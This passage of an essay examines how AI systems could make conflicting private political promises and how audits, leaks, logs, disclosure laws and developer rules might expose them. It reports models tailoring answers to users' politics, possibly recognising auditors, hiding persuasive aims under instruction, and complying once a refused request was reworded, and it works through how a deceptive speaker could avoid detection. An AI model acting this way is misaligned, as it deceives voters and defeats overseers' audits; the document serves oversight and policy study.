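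The researchers then had 4,088 Americans talk privately about the same proposals with one of six AI models, or about travel in a control group. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations, both overall and within groups defined by party and by initial opinion. The control group showed no such pattern, and the six models had very similar effects.

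This counts against the idea that private AI conversations inevitably pull people in whichever direction they already lean. But the AI conversations only partly resembled deliberative polls. Opinions moved closer together in the polls but became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, though the increase wasn't reliably larger than in the control group. Only the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one possible reason. Another is that people in a deliberative poll have to listen to one another.

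*DeliberationBench* measured changes of opinion, so it can't show whether the models gave everyone the same reasons. The researchers also set the models up as discussion partners and didn't tell them to persuade anyone, so the result is most reassuring about ordinary use of a company's chatbot. A campaign would give the same kind of model a side to argue, and in Costello and colleagues' last experiment, three of the four models nearly always argued for whichever side the researchers assigned.

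## How private messages come to be compared

If the senator's AI system makes conflicting promises about the steel tariff, she is safe as long as nobody compares them. Premise 3 of the escape argument is that what one person hears rarely reaches another. The parts manufacturer might still mention his promise to a mill worker or post a screenshot of it. An aide might leak the system's instructions. Researchers might pose as a manufacturer and a mill worker and record what the system tells each, and the company that runs the model might read its logs. A leaked set of instructions exposes the whole plan, while someone who sees a screenshot of one promise still has to find the promise that contradicts it.

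### Asking other voters

In the 101-voter election from Salcedo's model, a bad candidate tells 51 randomly chosen voters that she is good and tells the other 50 the truth. Suppose one of the 51 asks another voter, picked at random, what the candidate said. Of the 100 people he could ask, 50 heard the same lie and 50 heard the truth, so he finds a contradiction half the time. If he asks five people, the chance that all five heard the same lie is

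(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) × (47/97) × (46/96) ≈ 0.028,

or about 2.8 percent. The candidate has exactly the 51 votes she needs, so she loses the election if even one deceived voter finds out and changes his mind.

She can protect herself by lying to more people. By Salcedo's formula, voters still have enough reason to believe her if she lies to as many as 67 of them, which gives her 16 votes to spare. If all 67 ask one random voter each, about 23 will ask someone who heard the truth, and she loses. But if fewer than about 70 percent of the 67 ask anyone, she can expect to win. Many people never discuss a campaign message with anybody, so the 16 spare votes might be enough.

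People also don't choose whom to ask at random. If the senator promises mill workers a permanent tariff and manufacturers a temporary one, a mill worker who asks around will mostly ask other mill workers. Suppose that 95 percent of the people she talks to heard the same promise. The chance that five of them all confirm it is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. She would have to ask about 70 people to bring that chance down to 2.8 percent. She may also take her colleagues' agreement as evidence that the promise is genuine.

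Salcedo's candidate could use this too, by choosing whole neighbourhoods at random instead of individual voters. Each voter would face about the same chance of hearing a lie, so her claim would be about as believable, but neighbours who compared messages would find they matched.

A few people do talk across groups, however. If 10,000 mill workers each discuss the tariff with 20 people, and 1 percent of those conversations are with someone who heard the opposite promise, they will have 2,000 chances to notice the contradiction. The senator loses one vote if a worker notices it and says nothing, but she could lose many more if the worker calls a reporter.

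### Messages that spread by themselves

Economists have studied more general versions of this problem. Zhang (2024), in *Persuasion in Networks*, asks whether a speaker should address everyone publicly or give a message to a few people and let it spread. In one example, a drug company wants to show trial results to people who doubt its new drug, but not to people who already believe in it, since a bad result could change their minds.

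The model has a very large population of believers and sceptics. The company announces a rule for what it will say if the drug works and if it doesn't. It can then publish its message or send it to a tiny share of the population, chosen with full knowledge of people's views and connections. Recipients pass the message on only if it persuades them to buy.

Zhang proves that the company does no better by spreading messages through the network than by sending a public one if two conditions hold. The company must value each extra buyer at least as much as the one before, and believers must be at least as well connected as sceptics. To reach many people, a message has to go viral, and the company then can't control who sees it. The result still holds when people mostly know others who share their views. Such clustering works against the company, because believers see some messages more often than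 sceptics do.

A speaker can do better through the network than in public when sceptics have far more connections than believers, or when she prefers a reliable, moderate result to a gamble. A candidate whose supporters are almost a majority may prefer the reliable result, since she needs to win over only a few sceptics. One who needs to win over many does better in public.

These results count against a campaign that relies on its supporters to spread the word, but they apply less to AI conversations, because an AI system can contact every sceptic directly. Zhang notes that a speaker who can do this gets the best possible result. Suppose that sceptics think the drug has a 40 percent chance of working, and the company promises that, if the drug is bad, it will warn them one time in three. As with the candidate who commits to a rule for her public announcements, this is just enough to persuade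 them. A sceptic who hears nothing thinks there is an even chance that the drug works, so he buys it. The believers never hear a warning and always buy.

This succeeds only if the sceptics don't warn the believers. The main version of the model rules out such warnings, because people pass on only messages that persuade them to buy. It also allows only one message to circulate at a time, so nobody in it sees conflicting messages.

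### What a leak costs the speaker

In *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024) study what happens when some listeners see messages meant for others. As in Zhang's model, the speaker commits in advance to a rule that the listeners know.

In their example, a seller privately advises three buyers whether to buy a product that may be good or bad. The first buyer follows the advice even if the seller recommends every bad product. The second follows it only if she recommends bad products to him at most half as often as good ones, and the third only if she does so at most a thousandth as often. Her best private rule is to recommend good products to all three, and bad products always to the first, half the time to the second and one time in a thousand to the third. Each sale brings in 1, and after production costs she earns about 0.9 on average from a bad product.

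If the third buyer shows his message to the others, the seller's average profit falls from 0.9 to 0.002. The message almost always advises him not to buy when the product is bad and never does when it is good, so anyone who sees that advice knows the product is bad. Salcedo's candidate has the same weakness. She tells people she is bad only when it is true, so a single message saying so exposes her if it is shared.

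The seller can protect herself by making her warnings less informative. When the product is good, she tosses a coin for each buyer to decide whether to recommend it. When it is bad, she recommends it a quarter as often as before. A buyer who sees one leaked warning can then infer little from it, and she earns about 0.22 from a bad product even after a leak. However, she also turns buyers away from good products.

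Haghtalab and colleagues extend this to *n* listeners, each of whom may see up to *k* messages meant for others. They assume that the leaks are the ones that hurt the speaker most, and they require that everyone she has persuaded stays persuaded. They then compare her best result under this requirement with her best result when nothing leaks:

- If each extra listener is worth more to her the more she has already persuaded, the result can shrink by a factor of about 2ᵏ, up to a limit of about *n*.
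- If each extra listener is worth less, it shrinks by a factor of about *k* at most.

With ten leaks, the first factor is about 1,000 and the second about 10, ignoring constants. In the worst cases of the first kind, private persuasion becomes no better than public persuasion once *k* reaches roughly log₂ *n*, or about 20 messages for a million listeners.

Random leaks usually do less damage, though a screenshot posted publicly is a much bigger threat to the speaker than one shown to a friend. If *k* random people all show their messages to the same friend, she can keep a fixed share of her result however large *k* is, but her loss may grow in proportion to *k* if they post the messages where everyone can see them.

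In both models, listeners know the speaker's rule and draw the right conclusions from whatever they see. The students in Battaglini and Makarov's experiment often believed private messages that they should have ignored, so real listeners might overlook a revealing leak. On the other hand, the speakers in these models lose only the people who stop believing the message, whereas voters might also punish the senator for lying.

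### Conversations that share no wording

Contradictions between advertisements are fairly easy to document, because an advertisement has a fixed text that many people see. An AI system words every conversation differently. A senator's system might tell a manufacturer that a tariff is "a short-term measure" and tell a mill worker that the senator will protect her plant "for as long as it takes". Someone who compares the two statements has to decide whether they conflict, and the senator can argue that they don't.

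Comparing every pair of conversations is also a lot of work, since ten thousand conversations make about 50 million pairs. An auditor can avoid most of it by having a language model record the tariff's stated duration in each conversation and then sorting the results. But if the model misreads 5 percent of the conversations, a consistent senator will seem to contradict herself in 500 of them.

Language models also vary their answers at random. If a system supports a policy in 70 percent of its replies, no matter who asks, two people who ask about the policy will get different answers 42 percent of the time, even though the system isn't tailoring anything. This hardly matters for a promise, since the senator is responsible for both versions. But an auditor who wants to show that a system treats groups differently has to question it many times for each group.

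AI makes private messages easier to compare in one respect. Anyone can question a widely available chatbot thousands of times, posing as a different person each time, whereas researchers who wanted to see a campaign's letters had to wait for somebody to receive them.

### Audits with invented users

Social scientists can detect discrimination by sending employers nearly identical job applications under different names. Timoneda's audit of six AI systems adapts this method by varying the users' politics instead. Each type of user had 50 conversations with each system on each topic. Two AI judges classified the replies and agreed on 93.9 percent of them. A human coder also scored a sample of 700 replies, and 78 percent of those scores were within one point of the judges' on a 10-point scale.

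The audit mainly measures how far a system's answer moves toward the user's views with each step along a range of five political positions. On abortion, GPT-5.5 moved 0.79 points per step, or a little over three points from one end of the range to the other. The audit counts refusals separately. Scoring them as neutral answers could have made a system that answered only conservatives look balanced.

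A system's behaviour on one topic was a poor guide to its behaviour on another. DeepSeek declined most questions about abortion but answered most of those about Catalan independence, and its answers moved toward the user's view. After asking about abortion, users asked about guns, which they hadn't mentioned before. Only Grok's answers about guns varied with what the user had said about abortion.

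Audits also go out of date. The average answer on abortion barely changed between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, from 5.10 to 4.72 with refusals counted as 5, but the newer version's answers no longer moved toward liberals. Timoneda could detect this only because the earlier conversations were on file, since nobody can question Grok 3 any more.

Another weakness is that a system may also tailor its answers to the auditor. When Törnberg and Schimmel had models describe the person who was probably asking them a survey question, 94 percent of 353 replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. Telling the models that the user was a university researcher auditing AI barely changed their answers. A plain questionnaire may therefore measure what a system tells auditors rather than what it tells other users. Timoneda's users made small talk first, which looks more natural, but a speaker with something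 to hide could train a system to recognise scripted conversations.

A campaign's own system is harder to audit than a public chatbot because it contacts only the voters on its list. If it uses business records to identify factory owners, a researcher can't easily pass for one. But if it asks people what they do and accepts their answers without checking, a researcher with two phones on the list could give a different occupation on each and collect both promises in an afternoon. Letting voters describe themselves can save the senator money on data, but it also makes her easier to catch.

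### What developers test

AI companies run comparisons of their own. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes similar requests from opposite political sides, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the replies were equally detailed, engaged and well supported.

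By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of cases, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66. Anthropic's own model did the grading, but GPT-5 agreed with its judgments of individual pairs 92 percent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. The AI graders disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted replies that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

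OpenAI has a similar test, which Timoneda describes as about 500 prompts, each written with five political slants. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* says the test covers ChatGPT's text replies but not behaviour tied to web search. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, so the two companies' results aren't directly comparable.

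Both tests vary the request but leave out the user's identity, except where the wording reveals it. Anthropic's test rewards a model for arguing equally well for either side, an ability the senator's system would need to make conflicting promises. A model could get a perfect score and still give a conservative and a liberal different answers to the same question. Grok 4 scored 96 percent, yet Grok 4.3 later adapted to conservatives and climate sceptics in Timoneda's audit. The versions differ, but Anthropic's test and the audit also measure different things. Anthropic's test also covers only a single reply to a single prompt, so it would miss a system that gradually takes the user's side.

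Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test. They could also adapt it by asking the same question in both prompts of each pair and changing only what the user says about themselves.

### Conversations that users hand over

Audits show what a system tells invented people, so researchers who want to learn what it has told real people need those people's conversations. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected them for *Bowling with ChatGPT* through data donation, in which people request their own records from a company and pass them on. Three hundred ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries took part. Each had to have at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The researchers paid them $5 for their conversations and smaller sums for a survey and other files.

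People donated 138,000 conversations with 825,000 exchanges, from December 2022 to January 2026. The researchers used a language model to code whether people followed ChatGPT's suggestions about where to take the conversation. The share of conversations in which this happened at least once rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent. The study didn't compare what ChatGPT told different people about the same question, but the records could support such a comparison.

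Neither the users nor the company knew during most of these conversations that researchers would read them, which is a considerable advantage over an audit. But few of the conversations are likely to be about politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) classified 42,300 American conversations from WildChat, another collection of chatbot logs, and found that 3.5 percent were political. At that rate, the 300 donors would have had about 16 political conversations each, on many subjects and with several versions of ChatGPT.

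Rare messages are also easy to miss. Suppose the senator's system promises a temporary tariff to one recipient in a thousand and a permanent one to everybody else. A random sample of 300 donors would have only a 26 percent chance of including anyone who was promised the temporary tariff, while a sample of 3,000 would have a 95 percent chance. Researchers would be more likely to find the rarer promise if they recruited manufacturers, but they would first have to suspect that manufacturers were hearing something different.

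Some private messages become public without anyone recruiting people to share them. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) used campaign emails from the Archive of Political Emails, which lets researchers read messages from many campaigns together. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used ShareChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations that users had made public through links. Because people choose which conversations to share, such a dataset can't show how common contradictions are, but two contradictory promises in it would be enough to embarrass the senator.

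### The company's logs

The company that runs the model may be the only outsider with access to every conversation. If the senator's system runs on a company's servers, the company's staff could in principle read what the system told the manufacturer and what it told the mill workers. AI companies already search their records for misuse and faults. In a report on its Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic said one kind of unwanted behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the replies it monitored.

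A search of this kind could easily miss the senator's promises. A monitor that checks conversations one at a time would find nothing wrong with a message saying a tariff will end in two years. As Timoneda points out, differences in how a system treats people exist only across conversations. The company would have to look for them deliberately, for each customer and each issue. It would do better to read the campaign's instructions to the system, since an order to tell manufacturers one thing and workers another would be written there plainly.

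Even then, the company is a common audience only in a limited sense. It can cut off a customer, but voters won't learn why unless it tells them, and a business that sells confidential services has reasons not to. When the company is the speaker, voters would depend on it to report its own contradictions. A campaign can also avoid the company by running a downloadable model on its own computers.

### AI assistants as checkers

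Voters might make the comparison themselves, using their own AI assistants. The manufacturer's assistant could read the senator's texts and check her promise of a temporary tariff against her public statements and her bill. It could do this without being asked, which matters because a voter who likes a promise has little reason to look for a contradiction.

To catch a promise made only in private, assistants would need to share what their users had received. They could report just that the senator had promised a tariff lasting two years, without sharing whole conversations. Suppose again that one recipient in a thousand hears the rarer promise. If a million people receive the senator's messages and a random 1 percent of them let their assistants report to a common pool, about ten people in that 1 percent will have heard it. The chance that none has is less than one in 20,000.

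Nobody has yet shown that such a pool would work in practice. The senator's opponent could fill it with invented promises, so an assistant would need proof that a message came from her campaign. People would also have to trust the pool with information about whom they talk to. And if mill workers rarely used assistants, the pool might contain only one side of the contradiction.

Assistants also depend on the sources they search. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested AI fact-checkers with left-wing and right-wing leanings and found that their accuracy depended partly on which websites they were allowed to use. Requiring them to use a fact-checking site where possible helped them reach correct verdicts. Campaigns are trying to influence the sources that assistants search. *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report in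 The Jerusalem Post from October 2026, describes a consultancy's proposal to create hundreds of web pages for the Massachusetts candidate Mike Minogue, track what chatbots said about him, and keep changing the content until their answers reflected his platform. An assistant that checked a private promise against pages like these would mostly be comparing it with the campaign's own material, though it could still detect a promise that contradicted the pages.

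The assistant may also favour its user's side. In Timoneda's audit, systems of this kind gave conservatives and liberals different answers. If the manufacturer supports the senator, his assistant might explain away her two promises, while a critic's assistant might call them a lie. A shared pool could reduce this problem by showing everyone the senator's original messages along with any verdict.

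## Disclosure duties, legal limits and developers' rules

Auditors and voters can compare only the messages they obtain, but lawmakers and AI companies can make rules for the speaker. Some rules require her messages to be placed in a public archive, where everyone can read them. Others require her to tell each listener what she is trying to achieve, which helps a person listening alone apply the imperfection constraint. Under a few, she is expected to behave as though everyone could hear her, even when no one else can.

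### Public archives of political advertising

An advertising archive is a searchable public collection of advertisements, with details such as who paid for them. It lets a reporter or a rival compare the messages a campaign sends to different people, though it doesn't stop the campaign from varying them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has offered transparency tools for political advertisements since 2018. Such archives were voluntary, and Facebook's was incomplete, as the case of the FDP's climate messages showed. Open Terms Archive's *Political Advertising After the TTPA* concludes that a decade of voluntary schemes never produced a consistent minimum of visibility.

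The European Union replaced them with a legal duty in Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to one of its introductory passages, targeting leads to "fragmentation of the public debate about important societal issues". Every political advertisement must carry a label that identifies its sponsor and shows whether the advertisement was targeted. A longer notice gives the amount spent and the source of the money. Online advertisements must also go into a single European repository and stay there for seven years after they last appeared.

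*Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, adds that journalists, researchers and political parties can ask advertising firms for their records. A rival party has the strongest motive to look for contradictions, so its right to ask may matter most. The regulation also limits targeting. A campaign may use personal data to choose who sees an online advertisement only if it collected the data from the person concerned, with explicit consent for that purpose. It may not profile people by their political opinions. But the regulation doesn't cover whether an advertisement is true, so two conflicting promises could both comply with it.

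Meta and Google responded by leaving the market. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) calls the requirements unworkable, and the company stopped delivering such advertisements on 6 October 2025. Google objected that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably at scale. Bressanelli and Bernardi report skepticism about this objection, given Google's resources.

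The withdrawal removed a lot of material from view. In the 2024 European elections, parties had run more than 30,000 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and people saw them about 90 million times. Some platforms also restricted or closed their existing archives in the EU. Campaigns have lost one way of addressing voters separately, because they can no longer openly buy tailored advertisements on the biggest platforms, but they can still reach people by means that leave less of a record.

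Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) covers the September 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, where the parties' official digital advertising fell to almost nothing. The organisation thinks this helped the far-right AfD, which had accounted for only 2.75 percent of political spending on the major platforms before the 2025 federal election, while the Greens had spent about ten times as much. Those figures show which parties relied on advertisements, but not how many votes the advertisements would have won. The organisation has better support for its other point, that paid advertisements were among the few campaign tools with a verified sponsor.

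Some political advertisements also get past the platforms' bans. According to The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026), Meta rejects advertisements that break its ban when someone brings them to its attention. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) found systemic enforcement failures during Hungary's election in April 2026.

Only a pilot version of the public repository is running, which the Commission launched on 12 October 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Publishers may use the pilot voluntarily, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). They will have to use the repository only once it officially opens, and the Commission hasn't set a date.

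### Whether a chatbot conversation is an advertisement

It is unclear whether any of this applies to a campaign's AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, state flatly that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but its definition of political advertising is wider than that suggests. It includes messages that a candidate or party sends "by any means", whether they pay someone else or do the work in-house. If the senator were running for office in an EU country, a system that texted voters in favour of her tariff would seem to fit.

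The duties to label and archive an advertisement fall on its publisher, which the regulation defines as a business providing an advertising service. If the senator hires a company to run her system, that company may be a publisher. If her own staff run it, there may be no publisher, and then nobody would have to put anything in the repository.

A company that did have to file its material would also find conversations harder to submit than a picture with a slogan. The regulation gives smaller online publishers 72 hours to submit each advertisement, and the company could have thousands of conversations to file. Filing only the opening message would leave out the promise that the system made to the parts manufacturer ten minutes later, while filing every conversation would also publish what the manufacturer said.

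A general-purpose chatbot that answers a voter's question fits the definition less well, since no candidate is sending the message and the company presumably didn't design it to sway an election. But another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers some of what such chatbots do. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under that act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that from January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess risks to elections, publish an archive of the advertisements it shows, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

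The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unsettled whether the same duties apply to ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that chat could count as a system related to search, and that OpenAI would then have to include it in its risk assessment. OpenAI launched advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries days before the designation, according to MLex (2026). The archive will include those advertisements, but not the chatbot's responses to each user about the candidates.

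### Telling listeners what the speaker wants

People who can't see the messages others receive may still be able to protect themselves if they know the speaker's aim. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, is a modest start. It requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

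Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether such a notice makes people harder to persuade. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 UK policy issues with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The researchers chose issues from Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* study on which AI had been relatively persuasive. They told participants that a campaign for the policy was contacting them, and instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence while hiding that aim.

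Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but participants saw different disclosures:

- A control group saw none.
- A second group saw a card before the conversation, and a banner throughout it, explaining that they were talking to an AI chatbot.
- A third group saw the same card with an added warning that the chatbot's instructions were to change their opinion. It named the position the chatbot would defend, quoted its instructions and revealed that it would conceal its goal. The banner repeated that it was trying to change their opinion.

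Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the control group and by 13.1 points among those who saw only the AI label. After statistical adjustment, the difference between these two groups was 0.06 points, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Among people who also learned of the chatbot's intent, support rose by only 6.3 points.

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98 percent of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5 percent of the control group remembered a label they had never seen. Article 50 may therefore do little to limit persuasion by chatbots that people already recognise as AI. It could matter more for a system that poses as a small manufacturer.

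People who knew the chatbot's intent argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. A campaign that has to disclose its intent may therefore lose goodwill as well as persuasive power. The experiment can't show how many voters would refuse to talk after such a warning, because participants had to complete at least two exchanges.

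A speaker might be reluctant to give such a warning, but someone else can give a more general one. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people in a few sentences that developers can prompt AI systems to persuade or manipulate, and that these systems may present information selectively. They ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. The AI almost always argued against the participant's starting view, but the researchers randomised its side for people near the middle.

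In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. Those who had read the warning ended up giving answers 1.81 points less favourable to the AI's side across five questions, including which of two charities should receive $100. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the change in their views by 3.23 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. A warning that also revealed which side the AI would take reduced it by 3.50 points, not significantly different from the general warning.

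Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut attitude change by 48.1 percent, with a plausible range from 36.8 to 59.5 percent. General trust in AI did not fall significantly. Together with the British results, this suggests that reminding people that the system may have a motive matters more than telling them it is an AI. A schoolteacher or an election office could give that reminder without the senator's cooperation.

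Both kinds of warning leave out much of what a town meeting would reveal. The card in the British experiment disclosed that a campaign wanted to persuade people, but not who would profit if it succeeded. A similar card on the senator's system would mention her tariff but not her donor. Participants also didn't learn what the chatbot had told others. If a warning makes voters discount every campaign's claims by half, an honest speaker loses as much as one who makes conflicting promises, so neither has a new reason to be consistent. Orchinik and Rand want to find out whether warnings can make people more discerning instead of generally more sceptical.

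A card that quoted the chatbot's instructions could do more. If the senator told the chatbot to promise manufacturers a temporary tariff and workers a permanent one, everyone could read that on the card. The senator could write separate instructions for each group, but the manufacturer and the mill worker could then compare two fixed texts, which is much easier than comparing two conversations. This works only if the card is accurate, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend that such disclosures be binding and open to audit.

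### The ban on manipulation

The AI Act also prohibits some forms of influence. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, points out that a chatbot can draw on earlier conversations and that people tend to trust it as they would a person, and looks to Article 5 for a remedy. That article, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

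The parts manufacturer might have a case. If he keeps his plant open because the senator's system falsely promised that the tariff would end, he could lose a great deal of money. A retired teacher who votes for the senator because of a false promise has also made a decision she would not otherwise have made, but she would find it harder to show significant harm. A regulator would also need evidence of deception, which may mean finding the opposite promise made to the mill workers. The ban would be even harder to apply if the system told each group nothing false but left out awkward facts.

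Another part of the act may help regulators find that evidence. Bressanelli and Bernardi note that the act classes as high-risk any AI system intended to influence an election or how people vote, except for tools that voters never deal with directly. The act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic records of their operation. These records could let a regulator compare conversations, though voters would not see them.

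### Kant's test and Sidgwick's reply

Laws of this kind depend on someone checking. Philosophers have asked whether a speaker should say only what she could defend in public, even if nobody will check. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with being made public. He thought that if I can't reveal my principle without defeating my purpose or provoking everyone's opposition, the reason must be that the principle treats people unjustly.

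The test concerns the principle, so it doesn't require the speaker to reveal every act or motive. It is also only a negative test, because a principle that passes may still be wrong for other reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Kant also had in mind an ideal, rational public, which might disagree with the people at an actual town meeting.

Suppose the senator's principle is to promise each group whatever tariff it wants. If she announced this, neither the manufacturer nor the mill workers would believe her promises, so it fails. Varying her style passes easily, since she could tell everyone that she explains the tariff in the language each voter understands best. She could probably also announce that she gives each voter the true reason that matters most to him. But she could hardly announce that she avoids mentioning war to the manufacturer because he might then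 ask about Canadian steel.

One of Kant's examples shows a weakness in the test. He argued that a large state can't openly declare a right to absorb small neighbours, because they would unite against it. According to the encyclopedia, a state strong enough to ignore them could declare it and succeed. By this reasoning, a powerful speaker can pass the test with principles that would make a weak one fail. The test can also rule out secrecy that is harmless. If police announced the date of a raid on the local mafia, the suspects would leave beforehand, yet the raid isn't unjust.

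The police can avoid this difficulty by stating their principle more generally, since they could openly say that they conduct surprise raids. But the senator can do the same by saying "I use any lawful argument that helps the country", which sounds acceptable and conceals what she is doing. How much Kant's test rules out therefore depends on how specifically she has to state her principle.

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who judged actions by the happiness they produce, rejected the test's central idea. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that it may be right to teach one group openly "what it would be wrong to teach to others". In one of his examples, an occasional lie might do more good than harm, but if everyone learned that such lies were legitimate, the general feeling against lying would fade and people would lie much more. He concluded that the exception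 should stay fairly secret, and so should the case for keeping it secret.

Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject utilitarianism. Kurt Baier, for instance, called a morality known only to the initiated a contradiction in terms. Eggleston (2013) defends Sidgwick's side in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*. He distinguishes three demands that critics make of a moral theory: that it never imply that everyone should believe a different theory, that it never imply that anyone should, or, most strictly, that everyone be able to accept it and acknowledge it openly to one another. He thinks even the most plausible version begs the question and is too strict. A theory could be correct even though people would be happier if some of them didn't believe it.

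That argument is about which moral theories might be true, and it is little help to a strategic arguer. Sidgwick's secret exceptions are for someone who is trying to increase everyone's happiness and correctly judges when a lie would do so, whereas the senator wants her donor's money. Even if she had better motives, voters couldn't tell her apart from a senator who only claimed to have them, because the justification would be secret in either case.

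### Developers' published rules

AI companies have written rules that resemble Kant's test. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. If the senator used Claude to make her promises, Claude would have to ask whether it could tell the manufacturer what it was telling the mill workers. This test is narrower than Kant's because the imagined audience is mainly the person Claude is influencing.

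OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is more specific about politics. Its 2025 versions allow models to write persuasive political material for a general audience, but not material that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their political views. They also say models should not pursue their own agenda through means such as selective emphasis, or change their position just to agree with a user. These rules come close to requiring that models give all users the same answer to the same question, at least on matters of fact. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should be even-handed with people of different politics, although a business that builds on Claude can have it argue one side, for example in debate practice.

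Published rules let outsiders hold the company to a stated principle, much as the reporter can hold the senator to her argument about war. But the rules describe what a company intends, and its models may behave otherwise. In Timoneda's audit, GPT-5.5 gave liberals and conservatives different answers about abortion. In the British disclosure experiment, an OpenAI model worked from instructions to persuade people and hide that it was doing so. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested its opening messages, it refused on only one of the 60 positions, a flat tax even if people on lower incomes paid more, and only in five of ten attempts. After they softened the wording slightly, it complied in all ten attempts.

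An outsider could check the disclosure rule by giving a model a campaign brief, stopping the conversation halfway, asking the model what it was trying to achieve, and comparing its reply with the brief. To check the rule on political manipulation, she could tell the model to make opposite promises to two groups and count how often it refused. The flat tax example shows why she should try several wordings. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) proposes auditing chatbots across languages and interfaces during elections, which would show whether a safeguard that works in one setting fails in another.

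Such tests measure what a model does with an auditor's instructions, and the senator's own may be confidential.

### What publishing conversations would expose

The surest way to restore a common audience would be to publish every conversation, but that would reveal what the listeners said as well as what the speaker said. To find out how long a tariff will last, for example, a manufacturer might tell a senator's AI system that he is thinking of closing his plant, and his employees and competitors could then read it.

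Removing names wouldn't be enough to protect users' privacy. Digital Watch's *OpenAI pulls searchable chats from ChatGPT* describes how users' shared conversations began to appear in Google's search results. The conversations were anonymised, but some were about harassment and mental health. Users had ticked a box to make them discoverable, though critics doubted that everyone understood what this meant, and OpenAI withdrew the feature. A law that required publication wouldn't let users choose whether to opt in.

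Publishing only the system's half of each conversation would protect privacy less than it seems, because a good reply repeats what the listener said. People who expected publication might also stop asking frank questions, just as Federal Reserve officials became less willing to disagree on the record. Voters have a stronger claim to privacy than those officials did. Democracies commonly publish how legislators vote while keeping citizens' ballots secret, and an archive of AI persuasion could similarly disclose how systems persuade while keeping what voters tell them private.

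A rule could require the senator to publish her system's instructions and a list of every commitment it may make on her behalf. The manufacturer could then check the list for the two-year limit without revealing that he had asked about it, and so could a mill worker. The list would omit any promise that the system invented or that she had told it to make secretly. Auditors bound to confidentiality would still need to read a sample of the conversations to catch those promises.
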